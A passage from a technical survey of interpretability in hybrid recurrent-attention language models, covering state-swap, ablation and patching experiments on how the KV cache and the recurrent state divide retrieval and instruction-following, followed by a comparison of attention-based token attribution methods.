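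If "Seattle" ranks first at "border", the lens doesn't show which token put it there. Since J is linear, one could apply it separately to each term of the unrolled state. For position s, this gives

J (A_t ... A_(s+1)) B_s x_s

Multiplying this by W_U, with the divisor in the final normalisation held fixed, gives that position's contribution to the score of "Seattle". Wang and Reid did not try this. As with other decompositions, the short convolution could shift credit from "Needle" to the next few tokens.

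A researcher could test the result with patching, by running a second prompt about the Gateway Arch, which is in Missouri, and copying its writes at "Arch" and the next few positions into the Space Needle run. If "Seattle" is then no longer the top word read out at "border", those positions supplied it. If the answer also changes from "Canada" to "Iowa", the same writes carried something the model uses. If "Seattle" disappears but the answer remains "Canada", the model was getting its answer another way.

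## Instructions and facts in hybrid models: swapping the state

A hybrid model has both a KV cache and a recurrent state, so finding "Seattle" in the state would not show that the answer came from there. To find out which one the model used, a researcher has to block one of them or put conflicting information in the two.

According to *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (2026), the 24 recurrent layers of Qwen3.5-4B hold about 12.6 million numbers in their states. Its eight attention layers add 16,384 numbers to the cache for every token. The cache becomes larger than the states after 768 tokens, and after 100,000 tokens it is 130 times as large.

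### Removing attention

The simplest test is to switch off one kind of layer. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) hid a fact in up to 4,096 tokens of filler and asked three hybrids, RecurrentGemma-2B, RecurrentGemma-9B and Jamba-Mini-1.6, to find it. The models read the prompt normally, but the researchers zeroed the output of every attention head while the models wrote their answers. Accuracy fell to 0% in all three. Repeating the text and the question in the prompt, a technique meant to help recurrent models with recall, didn't restore accuracy.

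The models kept some of their abilities after the ablation. Without attention, Jamba lost only 6.6 points on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, but about 42 points on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. However, Michalak and Abreu point out that every layer after the first change receives faulty inputs, and each further change adds to the damage.

They also ran a narrower, more convincing test on RecurrentGemma-2B. When they hid only the fact's tokens from attention during the answer, accuracy fell from 50.3% to 3.7%. When they limited attention to those tokens, accuracy rose from 50.3% to 85.7%.

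### Gathering and aggregating

The MMLU score probably drops so much because the model has to answer with a letter, so it must find which letter in the prompt belongs to the right answer. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, found that transformers and recurrent models both do this in two steps. A gather head collects each option, such as "B. Access Point", into the option's last token. In a later layer, an aggregate head at the end of the prompt reads from these tokens, giving most weight to the right one. In a pruned version of the transformer Llama-3.1-8B, disabling either head lowered the MMLU score from 66% to about 25%, the level of guessing.

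Recurrent layers do the same job less sharply because some of their weight falls on neighbouring tokens. The pruned Llama needed one aggregate head to reach 98% of its MMLU score, while a pruned Falcon-Mamba-7B needed four to reach 86% of its own.

In hybrid models, attention performs the second step. Bick and colleagues disabled nine attention heads in Zamba2-7B, which combines Mamba-2 with a few attention layers. They disabled the heads only at the last token and left the recurrent layers unchanged. MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while accuracy on knowledge tests that don't involve choosing a letter stayed at 70%. The recurrent layers could not perform the second step in place of the disabled heads, although recurrent layers in other models learn to perform it.

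### Removing the recurrent layers

The opposite ablation is harder to interpret. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, removed all 18 recurrent layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B, which raised its perplexity from 7.6 to 268,337. Removing the six attention layers raised it to only 625. But the 18 layers are three quarters of the model, and removing each one also removed its feed-forward network. Removing 18 layers at random did even more damage on average.

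Falcon-H1-0.5B allows a fairer comparison because each of its 36 blocks runs attention and Mamba-2 side by side and adds the results. Removing the Mamba-2 paths raised perplexity from 5.6 to 295, and removing the attention paths raised it to 17.7. At least in this model, ordinary next-word prediction depends more on the recurrent paths than on attention.

Removing a layer doesn't show how much information the recurrent paths carry from earlier tokens, since it also stops that layer from processing the current token. To measure what the state carries, one has to keep every layer running and change only the state.

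### Keeping half of the memory

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, do this with a method they call split-prefill.

1. The model reads a context, such as a dictionary or an instruction. The researcher saves the KV cache and the recurrent state, counting the contents of the short convolutions as part of the state.
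2. The researcher restores both memories, only the cache or only the state, and leaves the rest empty.
3. The model reads a question, with all its layers working normally, and answers.

The experiments used four tasks: looking up a value in a dictionary of 15 to 30 entries, naming the item at a given position in a short list, answering an English question in the language the context required, and answering in the style of a character such as a pirate. The table gives the scores in percent. Another language model scored the last task.

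| Task | Qwen3.5-4B: both | State only | Cache only | Falcon-H1-3B: both | State only | Cache only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | 100 | 0 | 89 | 100 | 0 | 64 |
| List position | 100 | 0 | 98 | 96 | 0 | 83 |
| Language | 97 | 70 | 1 | 94 | 79 | 1 |
| Persona | 69 | 49 | 14 | 71 | 28 | 6 |

Exact retrieval worked only through the cache, while the language instruction worked almost only through the state. The model read the dictionary and the instruction equally recently, so a split between long-term memory in the cache and short-term memory in the state can't explain these results.

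A software fault could produce the zeros. Much public code for hybrid models ignores a restored state when the question arrives as several tokens at once, and silently starts from an empty one. Afendulev and colleagues therefore checked that restoring the state changed each model's output. The language scores also suggest that the state was restored, since a model starting from an empty state would have no instruction to answer in Danish.

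The retrieval result held in every model tested, with state-only scores of at most 2%. The instruction result varied more between models. Kimi-Linear-48B followed the language instruction 77% of the time from the state and 0% from the cache, while Qwen3.5-27B followed it 83% and 8% of the time. The difference was smaller in Falcon-H1-34B, at 41% from the state and 25% from the cache, and that model followed the persona instruction more often from the cache (33%) than from the state (18%).

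### One context's facts in another context's language

A state swap puts the model's two memories, the cache and the state, in conflict. Suppose context A tells the model to answer only in French and lists "copper" under a key, while context B tells it to answer only in German and lists "velvet" under the same key. The researcher combines A's cache with B's state and asks the model for the value. If the cache supplies facts and the state sets the language, the answer should be a German sentence containing "copper".

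Both parts of this prediction held on at least 99% of items in Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B, whichever context supplied the cache. In the larger Falcon models, the value was always right, but the language followed the state less reliably, so both parts held on only 87% to 89% of items in the 7-billion-parameter model and 71% to 72% in the 34-billion-parameter model.

The cache in this test still contained an explicit instruction to answer in French. Transformers follow such instructions through attention alone, so a cache is enough to carry them. The hybrids must have learned in training to rely on the state instead. The result also fits the earlier experiment in which Paulo and colleagues made an RWKV model tell a story in French by editing its state once.

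Hybrids may handle tasks taught by example differently. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, gave models example pairs, such as countries and their capitals, and averaged each head's output at the last token. They then added these averages to prompts without examples. In two hybrids, Hymba and Zamba2, the averages from attention heads improved the answers considerably, while those from recurrent heads hardly helped. This doesn't contradict the swap result, because recurrent layers may have influenced what the attention heads produced. But the state may not carry all the information a hybrid uses to determine its task.

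### Naming a language without using it

Afendulev and colleagues also asked the models which language they had to answer in. With only the cache, Qwen3.5-9B could name the language but usually didn't answer in it. It gave the language's English name ("French") 90% of the time and its native name ("Français") 5% of the time. With only the state, it gave the English name 10% of the time and the native name 95% of the time.

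The other half of the result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that has already switched to French can answer "Français" by naming the language it is writing in, without any record of the instruction. The test also used only 20 prompts per run. Falcon-H1-3B didn't show the pattern, giving the name in the requested language only 10% of the time from the state alone.

### Recognising words that were never there

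Afendulev and colleagues used a test from psychology to see what the state keeps from a list. The model reads words such as "bed", "pillow", "dream" and "snore", and is then asked whether "sleep" was among them. People often remember "sleep" even though it wasn't on the list.

| Share of "yes" answers (%) | Qwen3.5-4B: state only | Cache only | Falcon-H1-3B: state only | Cache only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
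| Word that was in the list | 98 | 71 | 72 | 71 |
| Related word that was not | 87 | 0 | 45 | 5 |
| Unrelated word that was not | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With both memories in place, neither model made this mistake. With only the state, both often accepted the related word but seldom an unrelated one, so they were not just accepting every word. The state evidently preserves the list's topic better than its exact words, plausibly because related words have similar keys, so looking up one partly retrieves the others.

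A second test used compound words. After a list containing "sunflower" and "moonlight", Qwen3.5-4B with only its state accepted "sunlight" and similar recombinations 32% of the time. When the list contained only one of the two parts, the rate was 18% or 5%, depending on which part. Afendulev and colleagues conclude that the state keeps the parts but not how they were combined. Results from the larger models make this less certain. Qwen3.5-27B accepted such words about half the time whether the list had contained one part or both, and Falcon-H1-7B accepted even unrelated words 68% of the time.

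### Is half a memory a fair test?

In normal use, a hybrid updates its cache and state together, so it never runs with a full cache and an empty state. Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, therefore object to experiments that combine the two. A low score may mean only that the unfamiliar combination disrupted the model. An empty state does disturb a hybrid's predictions. Kvedaras and Rasymas (2026), in *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models*, converted the memory of Kimi-VL-A3B, which has only attention layers, into the format of the hybrid Kimi-Linear-48B. When they left the hybrid's recurrent state at zero instead of rebuilding it, its predictions moved much further from those it makes with its own memory. The KL divergence, which is zero for identical predictions, was 0.344 instead of 0.082. But missing information could cause this as easily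 as the unfamiliar combination could.

Afendulev and colleagues accept that part of the collapse in split-prefill could come from the mismatch between the two memories. They reply that state-swap gives the same division, even though both memories come from real contexts and neither is empty. This is a good answer for facts and language. No single prompt would produce state-swap's mixed memory either, but a confused model would be unlikely to combine the right value with the right language 99% of the time. The reply doesn't cover persona or false recognition, which they tested only with half of the memory missing.

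The swap shows that the models took the value from the cache when each memory held one, but not that the state is useless for retrieval. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, find that the state determines which entry attention looks up, and Kale and colleagues find that some hybrids can retrieve a fact from the state itself.

### How the two routes share the work

On ordinary text, the state matters more than the retrieval tests suggest. In *LatentPort*, Villani (2026) had Qwen3.5-4B read 4,096 tokens of a book, transferred its memory to Qwen3.5-9B, and measured how well the larger model predicted the next 64 tokens. The average loss (lower is better) was 3.25 with no memory and 3.12 with only the cache, converted to the larger model's format. Adding the smaller model's recurrent state, copied unconverted, lowered the loss to 2.29. When the larger model read the text itself,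 the loss was 2.16. Conversion errors may partly explain why the cache alone helped so little, and the next 64 tokens of a book probably depend mostly on the few sentences before them.

Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Memory Pathways*, tested question answering over long documents, which is closer to what people use these models for. They used six sets of questions, with contexts averaging 84,000 tokens, and blocked either attention or the recurrent state from carrying information across the boundary between document and question. They then fine-tuned the model on question answering, once in the usual way and once with an extra training loss. For the extra loss, the model answered with attention to the document blocked, so only the state could carry information from it. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B in percent.

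| Training | Both routes | Attention only | State only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30.2 | 20.2 | 5.1 |
| Usual fine-tuning | 34.6 | 25.0 | 5.0 |
| Fine-tuning with the extra loss | 38.5 | 23.7 | 22.8 |

The original model relied mainly, but not entirely, on attention. The questions that could be answered by one route alone make up at most 25.3% of the total, assuming no overlap between the routes, so the model needed both at once for at least another 4.9%.

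With attention only, the original model kept 63% of its accuracy when the answer appeared word for word in the document, and 46% when it didn't. It kept 60% when one piece of evidence was enough, and 50% when the question required several. Lee and colleagues take this to mean that the state helps the model combine evidence and infer answers. That is plausible, but any disturbance to the model might reduce accuracy more on inference questions.

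Ordinary fine-tuning improved only the attention route. The same happened in a text-based game, where the success rate rose from 6% to 52% using attention alone, but from 2.5% to 4% using the state alone. The extra loss raised state-only accuracy on the documents from 5.0% to 22.8% without enlarging the state. The original model's poor recall from its state was therefore largely due to its training, and an investigator can't assume that two hybrids with the same architecture divide the work between attention and the state in the same way.

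## Looking up a value in hybrid models: what the state contributes

The state-swap experiments show that hybrid models take a stored value from the KV cache, but they don't show how attention finds the right entry. An attention layer computes its query from a residual stream that recurrent layers have already changed. If those layers supply the query's content, the state helps determine the answer without storing it. Zeng and colleagues tested this with a small dictionary, and Kale and colleagues with questions that take two steps to answer.

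### A dictionary with eight entries

Zeng and colleagues used prompts that each list eight pairs, such as "cherry=steel, mango=wood", and ask for the value of one word. The prompt ends with the start of the reply, "The value of mango is", so the model only has to supply "wood". They tested 100 prompts in each of three formats on two families of hybrids: Qwen3.5, which uses Gated DeltaNet, and IBM's Granite 4.0, which uses Mamba-2 and has attention in only four of its 40 layers.

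To find where the lookup happens, Zeng and colleagues cut Qwen3.5-9B off after a given layer and sent the residual stream straight to the output. The shortened model did no better than guessing among the eight values until it included layer 19, an attention layer. Accuracy then jumped two thirds of the way from chance to the full model's level. Scores on general-knowledge tests, by contrast, rose gradually with depth. They call layer 19 a reader, and found two more readers at layers 23 and 27.

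The smaller Qwen3.5-4B has its readers at the same three layers, all in the upper half of the network. This fits an experiment by Afendulev and colleagues, who kept that model's cache only for the lower half of its attention layers and found that the model could no longer retrieve values.

### Removal and transplantation

Qwen3.5-9B has three recurrent layers between consecutive attention layers. Zeng and colleagues treated each set of three as a block and intervened on it in two ways.

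Removal sets the block's recurrent outputs to zero at every position but leaves the feed-forward networks and attention layers in place. This tests whether the model needs the block.

Transplantation is activation patching between two prompts that contain the same dictionary but query different keys, such as "banana" in the donor and "ginger" in the host. The researchers replace the block's recurrent outputs at the host's last token with those from the donor. If the model then outputs the value for "banana", the block's output determines which entry the model looks up.

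The two tests gave conflicting results for the block just before the first reader (layers 16 to 18). In the first prompt format, removing the block left accuracy at 100%, but transplanting its output redirected the answer in 99% of pairs. The transplant figures for the other formats were 97% and 98%. Transplanting the output of any other block redirected no answers.

Although the damage didn't show in accuracy, removal cut the right value's lead over a wrong one from 23.8 logits to 11.6, and the share of layer 19's attention on the correct entry from 83% to 6%. Layer 19 no longer found the entry, but the later readers still did. They found it less reliably in a format that puts the value before the word, and accuracy fell to 76%. Two smaller models could not compensate in any format. In the first format, removing the corresponding block cut accuracy to 13% in Qwen3.5-0.8B and to zero in Granite4.0-1B.

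The first block of the network showed the opposite pattern. Removing it reduced accuracy to 1%, but transplanting its output at the last token changed nothing. When Zeng and colleagues replaced it with a fixed linear map that treats each token separately, accuracy returned to 100%. For this task, the first block evidently only has to put each token into a form that later layers can use. It does more for ordinary text, where the replacement raised perplexity from 10.6 to 44.7. Zeng and colleagues call this block Encode and the block before the reader Address. In the gather-and-aggregate account of Bick and colleagues, Encode resembles the gathering step and the reader does the aggregating, but that account has nothing corresponding to Address.

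### The query and the state behind it

The Address block could guide the reader by shaping its query or by changing the keys of the dictionary entries. To find out which, Zeng and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-9B with and without the block. They then computed the reader's attention using the query from one run and the keys from the other, in both combinations.

With nothing damaged, the correct entry received about 230 times the typical weight of the other entries. Damaging the keys reduced this ratio to about 120, but the correct entry still received the most weight on every prompt. Damaging the query reduced the ratio to about four, and the correct entry received the most weight on only about half the prompts. The block therefore acts mainly through the query.

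They then asked where the block gets the word to look for. They ran both prompts up to the second-to-last token, copied the donor's recurrent states into the three Address layers of the host run, and let the model process the host's last token. This redirected the answer in 99% of pairs. Copying the states of the first block, or of the block just before Address, had no effect. Giving Address the donor's input at the last token without changing its state also had no effect. So just before the answer, the state of these three layers contains the word that determines the lookup.

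The state doesn't have to hold the queried word for long, because "mango" appears again in the opening of the reply, a few tokens before the end. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the state could carry the word across a long document.

Carrying one word should also take little room in the state. In *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) converted a transformer of about a billion parameters into a hybrid, keeping only the ten attention heads most important for retrieval. The hybrid kept over 95% of the original's performance on retrieval-heavy tasks, and lost little when its recurrent state was made eight times smaller. Retrieval is harder for a purely recurrent model, which must store the value itself in its state, as in the phonebook task of Yarden and colleagues, while a hybrid can leave all the entries in the cache and use the state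 for the name.

The answer "wood" depends on both the "wood" in the dictionary, which supplies the content, and the "mango" in the question, which determines which content the model retrieves. A decomposition that follows only the retrieved content would miss "mango", much as LaTIM gives the name in a passkey question no credit for determining what the model reads out.

### Moving the block into another model

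Zeng and colleagues moved the Address block between Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0, which come from different companies and use different recurrences, without retraining either model. They fitted linear maps to translate between the two models' internal vectors, then tried two kinds of transfer. In the first, they transplanted only the block's output at the last token, as before. In the second, they inserted the whole block and ran it on the receiving model's sequence.

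The table gives the results in percent for the first prompt format.

| Donor and receiver | Answers redirected by the donor's output | Accuracy without the block | With a linear map in its place | With the donor's block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B to Granite4.0-1B | 98 | 1 | 24 | 92 |
| Granite4.0-1B to Qwen3.5-0.8B | 91 | 30 | 28 | 95 |
| Qwen3.5-9B to Granite4.0-7B | 99 | 0 | 14 | 94 |
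| Granite4.0-7B to Qwen3.5-9B | 83 | 35 | 30 | 46 |

The last row should be compared with a baseline of 75%, which is what the intact Qwen3.5-9B scores when it is cut off after layer 19. The researchers cut it off there so that later layers couldn't compensate for a bad block.

The translation maps can't explain the result by themselves, because a linear map alone scored at most 30%. Inserting the donor's block with its recurrent outputs set to zero did no better. The donor's recurrence therefore matters, and Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 seem to have learned interchangeable ways of carrying a queried word to the point of lookup. The test is undemanding for the maps, though, because the dictionary words came from a pool of 22 and the maps had to keep only those words distinct.

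### Several blocks in larger models

Six sizes of Qwen3.5 show how the arrangement changes with scale. The figures are percentages averaged over the three formats. When a model had several Address blocks, the researchers removed or transplanted all of them together.

| Model | Address blocks | Accuracy after removal | Answers redirected by transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 1 | 6 | 99 |
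| Qwen3.5-2B | 1 | 41 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1 | 94 | 70 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1 | 92 | 98 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5 | 100 | 98 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 3 | 34 | 75 |

In models with up to 9 billion parameters, one block guides all three readers, because the first reader passes the query on to the later ones. In the two largest models, the first reader no longer does this and different blocks guide different readers, so no single block can redirect the answer.

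The 27B model answers every question without these blocks, while the 35B model mostly fails, so size alone doesn't determine how much a model needs them. The 35B model is a mixture of experts, which uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, but one model of this kind isn't enough to show that the design causes the difference.

### The ball, Alice and the garden

In the dictionary task, the question contains the word to look up. Kale and colleagues studied questions where the model must first work out that word, which they call the computed key. For example, if the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, the model must look up "Alice" to answer "Where is the ball?", even though the question doesn't mention her.

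If a researcher copies the residual stream at the last token from one such story into another and the answer changes, the copied vector might contain the computed key, the finished answer, or a pointer to the row with the relevant fact. Kale and colleagues wrote pairs of stories in which each of these would produce a different answer.

| | Donor story | Recipient story |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Where is the ball? | Where is the pen? |
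| Alice's place | office, stated in row 14 | garden |
| Bob's place | not used | kitchen, stated in row 14 |
| Carol's place | not used | hall |
| Correct answer | office | bedroom |

After the copy, a carried answer would favour "office", the computed key "Alice" would favour "garden", and a pointer to row 14 would favour "kitchen". None of them predicts "hall", so it serves as a baseline. The key effect is the change in the score of "garden" minus the change in the score of "hall", and the position effect is the same difference for "kitchen". Across many pairs, the places exchange roles, so a model's general preference for one place can't produce either effect. (For the results in this part, the prompts used three-letter codes and two-digit numbers in place of people and places, with 17 facts in each.)

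In Nemotron-H-8B, an Nvidia hybrid with Mamba-2 layers and four attention layers, the key effect was largest at the input to layer 40, the last attention layer. Copying the vector there multiplied the odds of the key's place against the baseline by about 3.1, and those of the row's place by about 1.4. The vector therefore carries both the computed key and a weaker pointer to the row. When the researchers copied the vector after layer 40 instead, the key effect disappeared and the donor's own answer became more likely, because layer 40 had already turned "Alice" into "office".

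The same pattern appeared in all twelve models tested, including ordinary transformers, with the key effect peaking just before the layer that did most of the conversion. In hybrids with separate recurrent and attention layers, the attention layers did nearly all of the conversion (95% in Nemotron-H).

Models seem to vary in how cleanly they separate key from position. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) sorted the predictions of three small hybrids by how the model retrieved the item. Nearly half the predictions of RecurrentGemma-2B and Granite-4.0-H-1B fit none of the three mechanisms the paper tested for.

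### From the recurrent layers to attention

Kale and colleagues tested whether recurrent layers carry the computed key to attention. They used two donor stories with the same answer in the same row, one leading through Alice and the other through Bob. In the Alice run, they replaced the last-token outputs of selected recurrent layers with those from the Bob run, then copied the resulting vector into the recipient story.

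In Nemotron-H, replacing the outputs of three recurrent layers reduced the lookup for Alice to 10% of its usual size. Replacing three control layers, which had shown little sign of building up the key, reduced it to 72%. The selected layers are therefore important for finding Alice. The evidence that they specifically carry the replacement is weaker, because swapping them created 31% of the usual lookup for Bob, while swapping the control layers created 26%. In a small Granite model, one recurrent layer accounted for most of the effect.

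Eight of the 32 attention heads in Nemotron-H's layer 40 reproduced nearly all of the key effect. Holding all the heads at their original outputs eliminated the effect, and so did giving them their outputs from the donor story. The second result shows that the heads look up Alice's place among the recipient story's facts rather than passing on a place found earlier.

This agrees with Zeng and colleagues' result and extends it to a word that the model has to compute. But it applies only to hybrids that can do the task. Kale and colleagues required each model to answer at least 60% of the unmodified prompts, and three other hybrids answered fewer. The hybrids trained for *Physics of Language Models* (2026) also showed no reliable latent two-hop reasoning.

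### Reading a fact after the last attention layer

The hybrids in Kale and colleagues' memory experiment have two to eight recurrent layers after their last attention layer. These layers can't read the cache, but their states have been accumulating information since the start of the prompt. If these layers can still look up Alice's place, it must come from their own states.

The test uses the ordinary version of the story, with people and places.

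1. The model reads the test story, in which Alice is in the garden and Bob is in the kitchen, up to the last token of "Where is the ball?"
2. It also reads two memory stories. Both ask about Carol's cup, which is in the hall. One has Alice and Bob in the same places as the test story, and the other exchanges them.
3. At the last token of the test story, the researchers replace the states of the recurrent layers after the last attention layer with those from one memory story, and the model answers.
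4. They repeat this with the other memory story and compare the scores of "kitchen" and "garden".

The cache, the residual stream and the contents of the short convolutions come from the test story. The two runs differ only in whether the installed states come from a story with Alice in the garden or in the kitchen.

In four of the seven hybrids, the exchange moved the answer towards "kitchen".

| Model | Recurrent layers after the last attention layer | Odds of "kitchen" against "garden" multiplied by | Rise in how often "kitchen" ranks first, with the last attention update skipped |
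|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H-8B | 5 | 2.7 | 22 points |
| Granite-4.0-H-Small | 4 | 1.7 | 11 points |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 8 | 1.5 | 4.4 points |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 4 | 1.3 | 1.4 points |

When the model runs normally, attention has already put "garden" several logits ahead by this stage, so the exchange rarely changes the top answer. If "garden" leads by 3 logits, its odds against "kitchen" are about 20 to 1, and multiplying the odds of "kitchen" by 2.7 still leaves "garden" ahead by more than 7 to 1. For the last column, the researchers removed this lead by leaving out the last attention layer's contribution at the final token.

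Two controls strengthen the result. When the exchange involved two people the question doesn't depend on, the odds in Nemotron-H changed by a factor of only 1.06. The researchers also moved the facts to different rows, so that the place stored under "Alice" was no longer in Alice's usual row. In both models they tested, the answer followed the name more than the row. These layers therefore look up the fact by name, as in the associative-memory account of Mamba, and the model has computed that name.

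It's unclear why some hybrids do this and others don't. RecurrentGemma-9B showed no effect, which makes sense because its state is a vector rather than a table of keys and values. But Nemotron-H-47B and Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 also showed no effect, even though they have the same kind of state as the four models that did. The 9B Nano model does read from its state, although Nvidia made it by pruning and distilling the 12B one.

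The effect also depends on the kind of fact. In Nemotron-H, it disappeared when the facts were room numbers instead of places, although the model answered those questions more accurately. It was still absent with single-token numbers, so the length of the numbers isn't the explanation.

Nor does ordinary accuracy depend much on these layers. Replacing their last-token outputs in Nemotron-H with averages lowered accuracy from 69.8% to 67.3%.

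### Why the state alone retrieved nothing

These results seem to conflict with those of Afendulev and colleagues, who found that hybrids scored zero on dictionary lookup when left with only their recurrent state. They also seem to conflict with Michalak and Abreu's conclusion that their attention ablations proved "complete functional segregation", with only attention performing retrieval.

These results are consistent with the Address block. Afendulev and colleagues saved the state before the question, so it couldn't contain the queried word. With only that state, the model could still form a query while reading the question, but the cache held no dictionary to search. With only the cache, Qwen3.5-9B still found the value 94% of the time, because it could write the queried word into its state as it read the question. The same reasoning explains why Yu and colleagues' hybrids could find a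 hidden item after losing their saved states.

Michalak and Abreu's ablation stops the lookup itself. It shows that the models need attention to retrieve a fact, but it can't show whether recurrent layers help determine which fact attention retrieves.

Kale and colleagues found facts in recurrent memory, which is harder to reconcile with a score of zero. Part of the difference comes from the scoring. Afendulev and colleagues counted an answer only if its first word was exactly right, while Kale and colleagues measured changes in the odds. A state can multiply the odds of the right value over another by 2.7 and still score zero if the model's first word is always something else.

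The interventions also differ in what the last recurrent layers receive. In the memory swap, attention works normally before those layers, so the residual stream that reaches them already contains "Alice". With an empty cache, every attention layer lacks the context, and the last recurrent layers may receive a query too poor to find a fact that their states contain.

The models and tasks differ as well. The memory-swap experiment included none of the hybrids that Afendulev and colleagues tested, and three of its seven hybrids showed no effect. Michalak and Abreu tested one of those seven, RecurrentGemma-9B, and neither their study nor the memory-swap experiment found any retrieval from its state. One could separate these explanations by giving Nemotron-H only its state after a list of people and places, then measuring the odds it gives the right place as well as checking its top answer.

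In Nemotron-H and three other hybrids, the state works as an addressable memory, but attention usually determines the answer first. For now, Afendulev and colleagues' statement that the state "does not function as an addressable memory for retrieval at inference" is too broad, though it fits the hybrids they tested and the score they used.

### What removal tests miss

In Zeng and colleagues' first prompt format, the Address block determined Qwen3.5-9B's answer in nearly every prompt. All three readers follow the block while it is present. Without it, the later recurrent blocks still supply a weaker signal of the queried word, which is enough for the later readers. If Zeng and colleagues had only removed blocks and measured accuracy, they would therefore have concluded that the model doesn't use the Address block.

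Researchers have seen similar effects in transformers. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when one attention layer is removed, another increases its effect, and raised the question of which layer is responsible for the output. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured how much other components compensate. For example, if an attention head adds 0.5 to the right answer's lead, but removing the head lowers the lead by only 0.2, other components have made up the other 0.3.

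A component can appear to compensate without switching on in response to the damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, weakened the main signal for a true-or-false answer by degrees in four transformers. They found that many later components already push against that signal in the intact model, and that their contribution changes along a straight line:

contribution = a + gλ

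Here λ is the strength of the main signal, which is 1 in the intact model and 0 when the signal is gone. The component contributes a without the main signal, and g is a constant. If a = 1 and g = −3, the component contributes −2 in the intact model and +1 once the signal is gone. The answer partly recovers because the component has less signal to oppose. Of the 81 components tested, 52 opposed the main signal in this way.

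Zeng and colleagues explain Qwen3.5-9B differently, with a weaker copy of the same signal instead of an opposing one. Their removal results don't rule out opposition as a further cause, and Ahmad and colleagues tested only transformers. Under either explanation, the drop in accuracy after a removal reflects both what the component did and how the rest of the model responds to its absence. Measuring the right answer's lead can reveal effects that accuracy misses. In Qwen3.5-9B, the lead fell by half while accuracy stayed at 100%.

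Transplantation avoids part of this problem because it leaves a working signal in place and changes only its content. It can still miss a component when several contribute to the lookup. In Qwen3.5-9B, transplanting any one of the three Address layers alone never changed the answer. Granite4.0-7B looks up the value at two attention layers, each with its own Address block. Transplanting the first block redirected the first attention layer to the donor's entry, but the answer changed in only 3% to 6% of pairs because the second layer's lookup still targeted the original word. Transplanting both blocks changed the answer in 90% to 100% of pairs.

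## Comparison with attribution through attention

A transformer's KV cache keeps a separate entry for every earlier token, and each attention head's weights on those entries sum to one, unlike Mamba's. This makes a transformer look much easier to trace than a recurrent model, but a token's weight is a poor guide to its effect on the output. Current methods for transformers use the weights only as a starting point for further calculation.

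### Why attention weights mislead

In 2019, Jain and Wallace started a dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's output. They found that the weights correlate poorly with other measures of importance, such as gradients, and that one can often change the weights without changing the output much, as Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) summarize in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year that the answer depends on what one means by an explanation, and that a fair test has to take the whole model into account. For attribution the meaning is fairly clear, since a faithful score should predict the effect of removing the token.

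The arithmetic of a single head shows one way the weights fail at this. Suppose a head gives three tokens the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their values are the numbers 2, 1 and 3. The output is 1.0 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.9. If a researcher masks the second token, the other two weights grow to 0.71 and 0.29, and the output becomes 2.29. The token contributed 0.3, yet removing it raises the output by 0.39. In general, removing a token with weight a and value v lowers the output y by

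a (v − y) / (1 − a)

so a token whose value equals the output has no effect, however large its weight. The same holds in Mamba for a token whose input equals the current state, though the cause there is erasure rather than competition for weight.

Attention weights also don't reflect the size of the vectors they multiply. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) describe a common fix, which is to multiply each weight by the length of the transformed value vector. They add that the weights often don't capture indirect influence through residual connections and feed-forward networks.

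### Rollout and information-flow routes

Attention rollout (2020) is meant to capture indirect influence. It averages the heads in each layer and multiplies the layers' maps together, as Ali and colleagues later did with hidden attention. The information-flow routes method (2024) represents token vectors and model components as nodes in a graph. It scores each connection by how much closer it brings the sum to the actual output, the same measure ALTI uses.

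Neither method is clearly better than plain averaging. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, ranked the tokens of a prompt by each method on Llama-3.1-8B. They scored each ranking by the probability of the correct next token when only the top-ranked tokens were kept, minus its probability when only those tokens were removed, so higher scores are better.

| Method | Facts | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
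|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Mean attention | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| Information-flow routes | −4.3 | 12.4 | −0.5 |
| Layer-wise target propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

The last row shows the paper's own method, which sends the output word's vector backwards through the network and assigns some credit to the queries and keys as well as the values. Information-flow routes did worse than a random ranking on two of the three tasks.

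Pramanik and colleagues also found that rollout did badly. On all four models they tested, it gave more credit to an irrelevant story than to the passage containing the answer. (The size of their scores is hard to interpret, because their own method reached 5.1 on a scale whose definition allows at most 1.)

### AT2: learning which heads to trust

Some heads are much more informative than others. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that read a report of an American football game and then listed a kicker's three field goals. One head put high weights on the three distances in the report, while two others favoured unrelated words. Their method, AT2, learns a coefficient θ for each head and scores an earlier token s as

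score(s) = Σ θ_h × (average weight that head h gives to s during the response)

where the sum runs over all heads in all layers.

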